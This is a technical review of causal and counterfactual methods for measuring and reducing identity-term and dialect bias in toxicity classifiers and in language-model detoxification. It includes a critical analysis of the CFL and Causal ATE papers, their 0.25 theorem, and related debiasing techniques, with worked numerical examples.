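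A developer concerned about false positives could report the average for harmless contexts alone, which is 0.318. Feder and colleagues call an average within a chosen subgroup a conditional average treatment effect. The developer needs reference judgements to find the harmless contexts, because a biased classifier would miss some of these contexts. Averaging the change in log-odds instead would give 1.5 whatever the mixture of contexts.

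Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. If a word raises the classifier's score by 0.2 in half the sentences and lowers it by 0.2 in the rest, its ATE is zero. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) avoids this by averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction. This would not help with the word in the table, which raises the score in both contexts.

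### A dialect that no single word carries

Replacing one word at a time works badly for African American English (AAE). *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists AAE features such as the "be" in "They be waking up too early", which marks something that happens regularly, and the missing verb in "She tall". A missing verb leaves no dialect word to replace. The word "be" can be replaced, but it is common in every variety of English, so its ATE averages over many uses that are not specific to AAE. Suppose 10,000 sentences contain "be", 50 of them use it in the AAE sense, and a classifier raises the toxicity scores of only those 50, by 0.3 each. The ATE of "be" is then 0.0015.

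Replacing a word also leaves the rest of the sentence in AAE. Suppose a harmless AAE sentence scores 0.60, the same sentence with one word replaced scores 0.58, and a standard English version scores 0.05. The effect of the word is 0.02 and the effect of the dialect is 0.55. Nearly all of the error is present in both AAE versions, so comparing them cancels it out.

The treatment therefore has to be the dialect of the whole text. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) compares different tweets using an automatic dialect detector, but the tweets may also differ in subject and tone. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) adjusted for grammar, types of vocabulary and meaning in YouTube comments, tweets and two collections of interviews, and still found bias in most of the six toxicity and sentiment tools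 it tested. Grammar is part of the dialect, so adjusting for it may also remove some of the effect the study is meant to isolate. The remaining effect is closer to that of AAE expressions than to that of AAE as a whole.

The other approach is to rewrite each text in the other dialect, but a language model asked to change one feature often changes others. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and it also corrected the spelling. For one misspelt review, the rewrite raised a reward model's score from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should not affect the score.

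The solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites of the film review had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter was zero.

The method assumes that unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for AAE, because a model may tidy up an AAE text when putting it into standard English and then use too few of the dialect's features when translating it back. It is also unclear which changes are unwanted, since a spelling that looks like a typo may be part of how the writer represents the dialect.

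### Replacements that change the meaning

Identity terms are easier to replace, but the replacement can change what a sentence means. Replacing "black" with "expensive" in "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" turns a racist remark into a complaint about money. The reference judgement of toxicity falls sharply, so a good classifier's score should fall too. Bansal and Sharma therefore argue that a word's effect on a classifier should match its true effect, whether or not that is zero.

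Swapping one identity word for another can make even a harmless sentence stop making sense. "Gay couples can now marry" reports a change in the law, while "Straight couples can now marry" is puzzling and might be read as sarcasm. Feder and colleagues give a similar example from translating American into British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". Someone who changes "Muslim" to "Christian" in a sentence about an imam must also decide whether to change "imam". Changing both words keeps the sentence coherent, but the test then no longer isolates one word.

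The measured effect also depends on the replacement word. In the example from Madhavan and colleagues, "Gender1" added 0.06 compared with "Many" but only 0.02 compared with "Gender2". If a classifier added 0.3 to the toxicity score for every minority group's name, and each name were always replaced with another minority group's name, the estimated effects would all be zero. Causal inference normally assumes that each treatment has a single version, but the absence of a word has a different version for each replacement. An ATE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which replacements the researcher used.

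### Whether a social identity can be a treatment

Replacing a word in a text doesn't change who wrote it. Feder and colleagues note that scholars have questioned whether researchers can legitimately treat race as something they could change while keeping everything else the same. A person's race affects where they live, how others treat them and what they write about. For example, a Black writer's account of being followed around a shop has no obvious counterpart by a white writer with the same content.

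One response is to study visible signals of identity, such as names. This suits text classifiers, which receive only the text. A researcher can change a name, a statement of race or the dialect and measure the effect of each change. These are different treatments and can have different effects. Haq and Saldías found different effects for a statement of race and for AAE, and neither is the effect of being Black.

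*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) makes a related objection to research that treats AAE as just another non-standard variety of English. Researchers who do this can measure a difference in scores without asking how it relates to the way society treats AAE speakers. Estimating the effect of the dialect more precisely would not answer that question.

In some cases, the reference judgement should depend on who is speaking. For the insulting greeting from earlier, r is 0.90 between strangers and 0.05 between friends. If the classifier receives only the text, changing the speakers from friends to strangers does not change f, but it raises r by 0.85 and so lowers e by 0.85. The classifier makes this error because it treats all speakers alike, so it would pass any test of whether it does.

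### What invariance does and does not guarantee

Instead of estimating effects, a developer can require that they be zero. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a classifier as counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. Since f doesn't change, any change in r forces an equal and opposite change in e. Invariance therefore removes the bias only if the reference judgement is the same for both versions. It also allows any error that the versions share. A classifier that scores both "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" at 0.9 is invariant and wrong about both.

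Invariance can help when a classifier is used in a new setting. Suppose identity terms are correlated with abuse on the forum that supplied the training data but not on the forum where the developer uses the classifier. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that best predicts the labels on the first forum is also the best invariant classifier on the second. The two forums must have the same overall share of toxic texts and the same causal relationships. If readers assign the labels after reading the text, the link between identity terms and the label must also be purely spurious.

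The guarantee covers how well the classifier predicts annotators' labels. If annotators on both forums mark harmless AAE as offensive, a classifier that predicts their labels well will repeat their mistake. An invariant classifier may also be less accurate than one without the restriction, because it has to ignore every part of the text that the feature affects, even parts that would help it predict labels everywhere, such as the word "black" in the remark about doctors.

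Developers rarely have counterfactual versions of natural texts, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data. When readers label existing text, the implication depends on why the feature and the label are correlated. If they have a common cause, an invariant classifier gives each group the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity. If the correlation is purely spurious and comes from data selection, the distributions must match only among texts with the same label, which implies equal false positive and miss rates across groups. The 2017 hate-speech tweets were collected by searching for hate terms, so they look more like the second case, though other datasets may combine both.

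A penalty in training can push a classifier towards either pattern, but a penalty that doesn't suit the data can do harm. In an experiment on product reviews, Veitch and colleagues attached meaningless marks to common words such as "the", then changed the marks to see how many predictions flipped. The penalty that suited the data reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The other penalty got it no lower than 2.8% and also harmed accuracy. In a second test, on the tone of real reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

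An invariant classifier must show the right pattern, but a classifier that shows it may not be invariant. The pattern describes groups of texts, whereas invariance concerns each text and its counterfactual. A classifier could score some harmless texts about gay people too high and some abusive ones too low, and still give texts about gay people and texts about straight people the same distribution of scores.

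## The Causal ATE method and its claim to remove bias

Two linked papers use the average effect of replacing a word to detoxify language models without penalising identity terms. Madhavan and colleagues introduced Causally Fair Language (CFL) in a 2023 paper and applied the estimate to GPT-2 and to OPT, an open language model from Meta. Madhavan and Wadhawan then studied the estimate itself, which they call Causal ATE. They published a theorem and tests on seven classifiers in November 2024 at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. They write in the abstract that the method "removes this unintended effect", meaning co-occurrence bias.

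If the Causal ATE method did remove bias, it would suit developers who depend on third-party classifiers. They would only need to score many sentences with the classifier, without new labels or access to its training data.

### From a masked word to a table of scores

CFL begins with three toxicity classifiers, one each for offensive language, abuse and hate. All three are versions of HateBERT trained further on labelled examples. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that HateBERT did better than ordinary BERT in its makers' tests on three labelled datasets, OffensEval 2019, AbusEval and HatEval.

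The team took sentences from Jigsaw's comments and from a collection of tweets labelled for offensive language. To estimate a word's ATE, the software hides the word and uses a masked language model, which predicts hidden words, to generate replacements. HateBERT scores the original and altered sentences, and the software records the average effect in a table. Building the tables took 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and a developer has to build them only once.

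In the earlier example, "Gender1 people are stupid", the group word had an effect of 0.04 and "stupid" an effect of 0.87. Madhavan and colleagues used Perspective's scores to illustrate the calculation, but their tables contain effects on HateBERT's scores. The paper prints the results for six group words.

| Word | Effect on abuse score | Effect on hate score | Effect on offence score |
|---|---|---|---|
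| women | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Black | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| African | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Hispanic | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Muslim | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Hindu | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

All of these effects are small compared with the 0.87 for "stupid", as the method intends, but they still differ between groups. "Muslim" raises all three scores and "Hispanic" lowers all three, and their abuse scores differ by 0.15. The printed results leave out "gay", the term with the worst problem in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied. They also leave out HateBERT's scores for the same words before the correction, so readers can't calculate how much bias the tables removed. Because HateBERT produced every score, any penalty it has learned for a word remains part of that word's effect.

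Madhavan and colleagues checked whether the choice of masked language model matters by replacing RoBERTa with BERT. Only 2% of words had scores that changed by more than 0.2. That is reassuring for words like "stupid", but 0.2 is almost twice the largest effect in the table above, so the order of the group words could change completely without any of their scores changing by that much.

### Scoring a sentence and retraining the model

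CFL scores a whole sentence by looking up its words and combining their effects in one of two ways:

maximum form: score(s) = the highest ATE of any word in s

sum form: score(s) = the ATEs of all the words in s, added together

Madhavan and colleagues present this as a structural causal model. As each word arrives, an equation either adds the word's ATE to the sentence's score so far or sets the score to the higher of the two. The team chose these equations rather than estimating them from data. The equations imply that a word contributes the same amount wherever it appears.

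HateBERT takes a word's context into account, but the table does not. In the maximum form, "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" gets at least the score for "disgusting", just as an insult containing that word would. "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" contains no word with an obviously high effect, so it probably gets a low score. The table may therefore repeat both errors that other classifiers make on such sentences, even if its scores for identity terms are better.

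The choice of form also affects where the remaining penalty falls. In the maximum form, a group word determines the score only if nothing else in the sentence scores higher, so the penalty falls on otherwise harmless text. In the sum form, each group word adds its penalty to every sentence it appears in. The words in "Black Muslim women" add up to a hate score of 0.22, compared with 0.11 in the maximum form. The sum form also lets words with negative effects offset an insult.

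To retrain a language model, Madhavan and colleagues gave it openings from about 20,000 toxic sentences and had it write about 25 continuations of each. They scored the continuations with the table and trained the model to lower those scores. They used only toxic openings because the model rarely writes anything toxic after a harmless one, and so has little to learn from it. They suggest alternating this training with ordinary next-word prediction on non-toxic text to keep the model fluent.

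One clear advantage is speed. Looking up words takes much less computation than running a classifier on every continuation, and the finished model needs no extra components. The team's version of GPT-2 took 0.094 seconds per completion, the same as the original, while DExperts took 0.186 seconds and PPLM took 25 seconds.

### Toxicity after retraining

The team tested small versions of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (350 million). Each model completed each of 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times, and Perspective scored the completions. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5, for OPT with the maximum form and GPT-2 with the sum form. The results for the other two combinations were similar.

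| Model and type of opening | Opening and continuation: before | After CFL | Continuation alone: before | After CFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, non-toxic | 23.7% | 12.0% | 32.7% | 19.9% |
| OPT, toxic | 96.6% | 96.6% | 77.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-2, non-toxic | 17.9% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-2, toxic | 97.8% | 96.8% | 74.9% | 75.7% |

After non-toxic openings, CFL roughly halved the rate for OPT and cut it by about 40% for GPT-2. After toxic openings, the main measure barely changed, partly because Perspective scored the opening and continuation together, so a text that began with an insult could still score as toxic when the continuation was harmless. Scores for the continuation alone are a better test of what the model wrote. By that measure, OPT improved slightly after toxic openings and GPT-2 became slightly worse, although both had trained on toxic openings.

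Madhavan and colleagues conclude that CFL does better than earlier methods after non-toxic openings, comparing its 11% for GPT-2 with 17% for PPLM and 23% for DAPT. But they note that the figures for other methods come from different subsets of RealToxicityPrompts, and the numbers don't seem comparable at all. GPT-2 with no detoxification scored 17.9% in their own test, better than DAPT's 23%. When Liu and colleagues tested both in the same way, DAPT did better than unmodified GPT-2. The same problem affects toxic openings, where PPLM's 49% looks far better than CFL's 97%.

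The paper's examples of successful detoxification are also weak evidence. One opening is "And yet when you search for the truth you often find answers that butt". After CFL training, GPT-2 completed the last word and continued the sentence as "buttress your beliefs". Another opening ends in "ass", which became "assimilation". These openings had high toxicity scores because they were harmless sentences cut off in the middle of a word. An ordinary language model could easily complete them harmlessly too.

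More fundamentally, the experiments don't isolate the causal step. Madhavan and colleagues did not train a comparison model using HateBERT's ordinary scores, or using the share of toxic sentences that contain each word. Either comparison would have shown whether the ATE table reduced toxicity with less harm to particular groups than a simpler penalty on the same words. Without one, the results show only that penalising toxic words reduces toxicity after harmless openings, and such a penalty does not require causal reasoning.

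### Loss gaps for text about particular groups

The team tested for unintended bias with BOLD, a collection of texts for measuring bias by gender, race, religion and other attributes. In their chart, CFL has smaller loss gaps on sentences about protected groups than Welbl and colleagues had found for other methods.

The models in this comparison were trained very differently. Welbl and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on filtered web pages, while CFL adjusted finished models that had already learned from unfiltered text. One would expect smaller loss gaps from CFL even if its word scores were no less biased than Perspective's.

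CFL also changed the models' behaviour less, especially after toxic openings. A method that did nothing would have a loss gap of zero, so a fair comparison would adjust the methods to reduce toxicity by the same amount before comparing their gaps. Even then, a small loss gap would be only weak evidence that a model treats a group fairly. Neither paper tested AAE.

Madhavan and colleagues also chose their training settings partly by the models' HateBERT scores, so the same classifier supplied the penalty and helped select the final models. Perspective provided a partly separate check on toxicity. The team did not ask people to judge the output, which they list as a limitation of the study.

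### The 0.25 theorem

Madhavan and Wadhawan try to prove that a word that only accompanies toxicity can't receive a high score. They call such a word a spurious correlate. Their proof uses an artificial classifier that knows only how often each word appears in toxic sentences. The share of toxic sentences among those containing a word w is share(w), as defined earlier, and the classifier gives a sentence the highest share of any of its words:

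f(s) = max share(w), over all words w in s

If 90% of the sentences containing "stupid" are toxic and no other word in a sentence has a higher share, the sentence scores 0.9. The theorem makes two assumptions about a spurious word:

- Any replacement for the word has a lower share than the highest-scoring word in the rest of the sentence.
- In every sentence labelled toxic, the rest of the sentence contains a word with a higher share than the spurious word.

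Let p be the spurious word's own share. The proof treats sentences labelled toxic and sentences labelled harmless separately.

In a sentence labelled toxic, some other word has a higher share than the spurious word and sets the score. Replacing the spurious word leaves that other word in place, and the replacement is too mild to change the maximum, so the effect is zero.

In a sentence labelled harmless, the spurious word may have the highest share. Replacing it then lowers the score, but by no more than p, because the score was p to begin with. These sentences make up 1 − p of all those containing the word. Averaging over both kinds gives

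ATE ≤ p × 0 + (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the ATE cannot exceed 0.25. For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, with a share of about 58%, the limit is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24.

The proof is correct for this classifier under these assumptions. If a developer scores sentences with the ATE table and the maximum form, the score of a harmless sentence whose highest-scoring word is "gay" would drop from 0.58 to 0.24 or less. At a threshold of 0.5, the sentence would no longer be a false positive. But a language model trained against the score itself would still receive a penalty of up to 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 penalty that made mentions of a gay teacher much rarer in the earlier reinforcement learning example.

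### What a low average permits

In the proof, a spurious word's effect is zero in toxic sentences, so the whole average comes from harmless ones, where a penalty does damage. The next table shows the limit for words with different shares, alongside the largest effect that the proof allows in a single harmless sentence.

| Share of the word's sentences labelled toxic | Limit on the ATE | Largest possible effect in a harmless sentence |
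|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The average can hide a penalty here, as in the earlier log-odds example, because the last word in the table has the lowest limit but could cause the worst false positives.

*Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rules for automated decisions, such as college admissions. It finds that if a regulator limits only an average effect, a system that optimises its results will almost always treat some subgroups unfairly, and outsiders will struggle to detect this from the decisions.

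A low ATE doesn't prove that a word is harmless either. Suppose "stupid" and "disgusting" always appear together in a dataset, and 90% of the sentences containing them are toxic. Replacing either word leaves the other in place, so the classifier's score stays at 0.9 and both words have an ATE of zero. A table built from these effects wouldn't penalize either insult in "You are stupid and disgusting".

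Real insults also appear on their own, so their ATEs would not usually fall to zero. But the more often insults appear together, the lower each one's ATE would be. The theorem sets an upper limit on the ATEs of spurious words but no lower limit on those of insults, so it doesn't guarantee that a threshold of 0.25 would separate the two.

### Other classifiers and the sum form

Madhavan and Wadhawan point out that anyone can calculate an ATE with any classifier, but their theorem covers only the classifier that takes the highest share. HateBERT, which CFL used, combines information from the whole sentence, and the proof doesn't limit how much a harmless word can affect its score.

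The log-odds classifier from the previous section shows how the limit can fail. Without the word, it gave a toxic sentence a score of 0.924 and a harmless one 0.182. Suppose the word adds 3 to the log-odds. The toxic sentence's score then rises by 0.07 to 0.996, and the harmless sentence's score rises by 0.64 to 0.817. If half of the sentences containing the word are toxic for other reasons, the word's ATE is about 0.35. This is well above 0.25, even though the word is still spurious because something else makes the toxic sentences toxic.

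The limit for a whole sentence also depends on the maximum form. If every word in a sentence has an ATE of at most 0.25, the maximum is also at most 0.25. In the sum form, four words at 0.25 add up to 1, the top of the scale. CFL used the sum form for two of its four models, so the theorem would not rule out large penalties on harmless sentences for those models, even if HateBERT behaved like the classifier in the proof.

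### When the labels are biased

The theorem's second assumption fits co-occurrence bias. In "Gender1 people are stupid", the label is explained by "stupid", which is a worse word than "Gender1". The assumption can fail under label bias, because annotators may mark a sentence as toxic when it contains nothing worse than the word they misjudged.

Suppose annotators wrongly mark as toxic half of the harmless sentences containing a dialect word, so the word's share is 0.5. In each of these sentences, the highest share among the other words is 0.1, and the replacement has a share of 0.05.

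| | Highest share in the rest of the sentence | Share of the word or replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After replacement | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in every sentence, so the ATE is 0.4. The first assumption holds, because the replacement is milder than the rest of the sentence. The second fails, because the sentences labelled toxic contain no worse word. The causal calculation is correct, since the word does cause the classifier's high score, but the classifier learned from wrong labels.

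The limit weakens gradually as such sentences become more common. If a fraction q of the sentences labelled toxic contain no worse word, those sentences can each contribute an effect of up to p, and the limit becomes

ATE ≤ p(1 − p) + q × p²

With p at 0.5, the limit is 0.25 when q is zero, 0.30 when q is 20% and 0.50 when q is 100%.

"I saw his ass yesterday" is likely to break the assumption in practice, because it contains no ruder word to explain the label "offensive". Genuine abuse can break it too. In the remark about black doctors, "black" may well have the highest share of any word, so the table would attribute the remark's toxicity to the group's name.

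A developer could check the second assumption by counting the toxic sentences in which no other word has a higher share. Madhavan and Wadhawan cite results from CFL to support the first assumption but report no such count for the second, which they treat as part of what makes a word spurious. The theorem therefore means that a word's ATE will be low if other words are responsible for the toxicity labels. A developer would still need to find out which words meet that condition, and biased labels make this hard to determine from the data.

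### Tests on seven classifiers

For the published version, Madhavan and Wadhawan trained seven classifiers on each of two collections. Four use standard statistical methods, and three are small neural networks with one to three hidden layers. All seven receive only a text's word counts, so they ignore word order.

One collection consists of tweets labelled for offensive language. Madhavan and Wadhawan describe the other as comments from Yahoo! News, but Gao (2017), in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, describes it as 1,528 comments on ten Fox News articles. Few of those comments are likely to contain any particular identity term, so some of the estimates may be based on only a few sentences. Gao also found that classifiers did better when they were given a comment's context, such as the article and the writer's screen name, which the word counts leave out.

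Madhavan and Wadhawan compared each classifier's prediction for a group word with the word's ATE. Their results for "gay" were the following.

| Classifier | News comments: prediction | News comments: ATE | Tweets: prediction | Tweets: ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.470 | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.098 |
| Support vector machine | 0.371 | 0.154 | 0.265 | 0.033 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.653 | 0.204 | 0.269 | 0.003 |
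| Naive Bayes | 0.657 | 0.107 | 0.539 | 0.070 |
| Neural network, one layer | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 | 0.114 |
| Neural network, two layers | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.993 | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

With the news comments, the ATE is far below the prediction for every classifier. No ATE for the five group words tested exceeded 0.217, so the limit of 0.25 held in practice for classifiers that the theorem doesn't cover. But the effects of "gay" in the news comments are still between 0.107 and 0.217, and the correct effect is zero if the word itself is harmless.

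The drop from prediction to ATE also exaggerates the improvement. A prediction is a score, while an ATE is the difference between two scores, so the ATE will usually be smaller even for a classifier with no bias. For example, gradient boosting on the tweets gave the same prediction, 0.269, for "African", "black", "female", "gay" and "hispanic". It had probably learned nothing about these words and gave each the score it gives to a text with no informative words. Their ATEs were between 0.003 and 0.033. Madhavan and Wadhawan count the differences, all above 0.23, as reductions in bias, but the classifier probably had little bias on these words in the first place.

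A fairer comparison uses the same classifier's predictions on the news comments. It gave "African", "female" and "hispanic" the same score, 0.225, which is probably its score for any uninformative text. "Gay" scored 0.653, about 0.43 higher. The ATE of 0.204 is roughly half of that difference, whereas comparing it directly with 0.653 makes it seem that the method removed more than two thirds of the bias.

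With the neural networks, the ATE was higher than the prediction in 15 of the 30 results across the two collections and five words. The largest of these differences was for "African" in the tweets, where the three-layer network predicted 0.000 and the ATE was 0.200. A developer who replaced that prediction with the ATE would introduce a penalty for the word.

Madhavan and Wadhawan offer two explanations that don't fit together well. In their discussion, they suggest that the method corrected too much or that the networks had learned too little. In a note under the full results, they suggest that the networks had overfitted, memorising the tweets instead of learning general patterns, and therefore gave scores close to 0 or 1. Overfitting seems more likely. Replacing one word can flip an overfitted network's prediction from 1 to 0, and if this happened in a fifth of the sentences containing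 a word, that word would have an ATE of 0.2.

Most importantly, the tests don't measure how many harmless sentences each classifier flagged before and after the correction, or how many abusive ones it missed. They also include no insults for comparison, so a procedure that lowered every word's score by the same proportion would have looked just as successful. A suitable test would use the ATE table to score whole sentences from a set such as HateCheck and compare the results with reference judgements.

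### What the two papers claim

Madhavan and Wadhawan make a stronger claim in the 2024 abstract than in some other parts of the paper. In the abstract, they write that Causal ATE removes the unintended effect and that the problem "can be solved", and they later describe causal graphs as immune to spurious correlations. The title uses the weaker word "mitigates", however, and in the limitations section they write that their approach has "not completely eliminated the problem". They explain that the calculation relies on hate-speech detectors such as HateBERT, which tend to overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minorities.

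The CFL paper contains the same tension. In its appendix, it says the structural causal model is not susceptible to spurious correlations because it measures what happens when a word changes. But the paper's first stated limitation is its reliance on third-party classifiers with known biases, and Madhavan and colleagues say they don't claim to have completely eliminated the problem. Both papers warn that relying on such classifiers can defeat the purpose of fairness.

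The more cautious statements fit the evidence better. Replacing words can reduce the toxicity that a classifier attributes to an identity term because of the insults around it. The remaining effects of "gay" in the 2024 tests are consistent with a partial correction, but its size can't be established without reference judgements. The claim that the method removes bias holds only if the classifier has learned no penalty for the word itself, and the theorem's assumptions exclude cases where it learned one from annotators' labels.

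The 2024 paper also adds no evidence about generated text, although its title includes "controlled text generation". It trains classifiers but doesn't retrain a language model, so the chart of loss gaps in CFL is the only direct evidence that the method makes a language model less biased.

### A later method that looks inside the model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, cite both papers and describe them as methods that work on tokens or generated text. Their own method intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They select the heads using a different causal measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

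PNS = P(toxic if the feature is present, and not toxic if it is absent)

If a head has a high value, toxicity should usually appear when its feature is present and not when it is absent. Calculating the true value would require seeing the same text with and without the feature, so the method estimates a lower limit from labelled examples. As the model writes, the method shifts the output of the selected heads in the direction that separates non-toxic sentences from toxic versions of them.

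Wang and colleagues included a comparison that CFL lacked, applying the same kind of shift to heads chosen for how accurately they predicted toxicity, without the causal measure. For Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, the average Detoxify score on prompts based on ToxiGen was 0.250 with no intervention, 0.208 with the heads chosen for accuracy and 0.183 with the heads chosen by the causal measure. This suggests that the causal selection itself contributed to the reduction.

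Two people also rated a sample of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.203 with the simpler selection and to 0.184 with the causal one. The difference between the two selections amounts to about one text in 60, so the ratings are better evidence for the overall reduction than for the causal step.

Intervening inside the model doesn't avoid the problem of biased judgements. The method learns what toxicity is from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, many of them written by another language model, Vicuna-13B. Wang and colleagues warn that Vicuna's biases could carry over into the intervention, and that people could use the method to censor marginalised voices. They also don't claim to have fully identified causes within the language model. They did not test CFL or report results by group, so their experiments don't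 show whether selecting heads by causal effect does less harm to text about minorities.

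## Other causal and counterfactual corrections

Causal ATE leaves the toxicity classifier unchanged and corrects only the word scores that a developer derives from it. Other methods retrain the classifier, subtract part of its score, combine it with other classifiers, or alter the language model. A developer who rents a third-party classifier can use only some of these methods, and each leaves a different part of the error uncorrected.

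### Training a classifier to score pairs alike

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, began with a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. Their main method retrains the classifier with a penalty for scoring a comment and its counterfactual text differently:

total loss = Σ loss(f(x), label) + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

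Here x is a training comment, x′ is a copy with each identity term swapped for another at random, f is the score and g is the same score in log-odds. The developer chooses the strength λ. For the two sentences above, the log-odds are 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds 7.8 × λ to the loss. The pair would add nothing if the classifier gave both sentences the same score.

Using log-odds keeps the penalty from fading when the scores are close to 0 or 1.

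The team trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using a list of 35 identity terms, and tested on short comments from another forum. They compared the penalty with two simpler methods. Augmentation adds the swapped copies to the training data with the original labels, and blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. The gaps in the table are average differences in score between harmless comments and their swapped copies.

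| Method | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, other terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness closes the gap by design, because the classifier can't tell which group a comment mentions. But it scores both sentences at 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flags both. It also can't treat "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" as equivalent, because they differ by more than one word. The penalty does much better on the first pair. For terms outside the training list, though, it removes only about a sixth of the gap, so a developer has to know in advance which terms to put on the list.

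### When the scores should differ

"That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier required to give both sentences the same score will either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence. Stereotypes that people apply to only one group cause the same problem.

The team applied the penalty only to harmless comments, reasoning that asymmetric pairs are rarer among them. The gap on toxic comments still fell, from 0.241 to 0.029, even though the penalty was not applied to those comments. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and training had made the lists for different identity terms almost interchangeable, so the network could barely distinguish the groups in any comment. The lists' average similarity was 0.81 at the strongest setting, compared with 0.25 without correction,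 on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

The drawback is that the classifier misses more abuse. With λ at 5, it got 83 comments with identity terms wrong that the uncorrected classifier had got right, while only 20 changed in the other direction. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual. The average difference in false positive rates between identity terms fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the average difference in miss rates grew from 0.082 to 0.112. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96 for every method, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have noticed neither change.

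*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a newer guard model, uses counterfactual pairs the other way round. It keeps the topic and wording of a text close to the original and changes the intent, so two texts about chlorine gas can have opposite labels. The guard learns not to judge a text by a single word, without having to treat an insult and its harmless counterpart alike. The pairs target dangerous topics such as malware and suicide, not identity groups. A version for reclaimed slurs would need someone to judge which uses are hostile. The guard also trains on tens of thousands of records from other projects' safety datasets, so those projects' judgements still shape it.

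Another approach adds training comments in which toxicity does not depend on the identity mentioned, and pushes the classifier to represent toxicity and identity separately. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) tested this on Civil Comments, where the classifier lost less accuracy than a baseline when a link between toxicity and mentions of women disappeared. The researchers created that link by choosing which comments to include, so the test covers skewed sampling but not wrong labels.

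### Subtracting a word's direct effect

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, try to keep the useful information in identity terms with their Counterfactual Causal Debiasing Framework. They distinguish what a word contributes by itself from what it contributes together with its context. If Y(sentence, word) is the classifier's output in log-odds, then

total effect = Y(sentence, word) − Y(nothing, nothing)

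direct effect = Y(nothing, word) − Y(nothing, nothing)

corrected output = total effect − direct effect = Y(sentence, word) − Y(nothing, word)

The direct effect is the classifier's reaction to the word without any context. The calculation below uses invented numbers, and the classifier flags the text when its output is above zero.

| | "I am a gay man" | "Gay people are disgusting" |
|---|---|---|
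| Output for the whole sentence | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Output for "gay" alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output for no input | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total effect | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Direct effect of "gay" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Corrected output | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The original classifier flags both sentences, and the corrected one flags only the insult.

To calculate the direct effect, Lu and colleagues train a classifier with three branches. One reads the whole sentence, one reads only the words on a public list of suspicious terms, and one combines the two. For each new text, they subtract the word branch's output when the other two receive no input. The real system multiplies the branches' outputs instead of adding them, but the subtraction works the same way.

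The team trained and tested on the 2018 tweets in which Sap and colleagues had found that annotators' labels were correlated with AAE. The results are for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The uncorrected false-positive figures come from an earlier paper.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all tweets | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| False positives, neutral identity terms such as "gay" | 8.4% | 2.9% |
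| False positives, identity terms listed as offensive | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| False positives, other swear words | 63.4% | 57.2% |

In a further test, a classifier that used only the combined branch, without the subtraction, had a false positive rate of 7.6% on neutral identity terms. Most of the improvement therefore came from the causal step, the subtraction, rather than from the new design.

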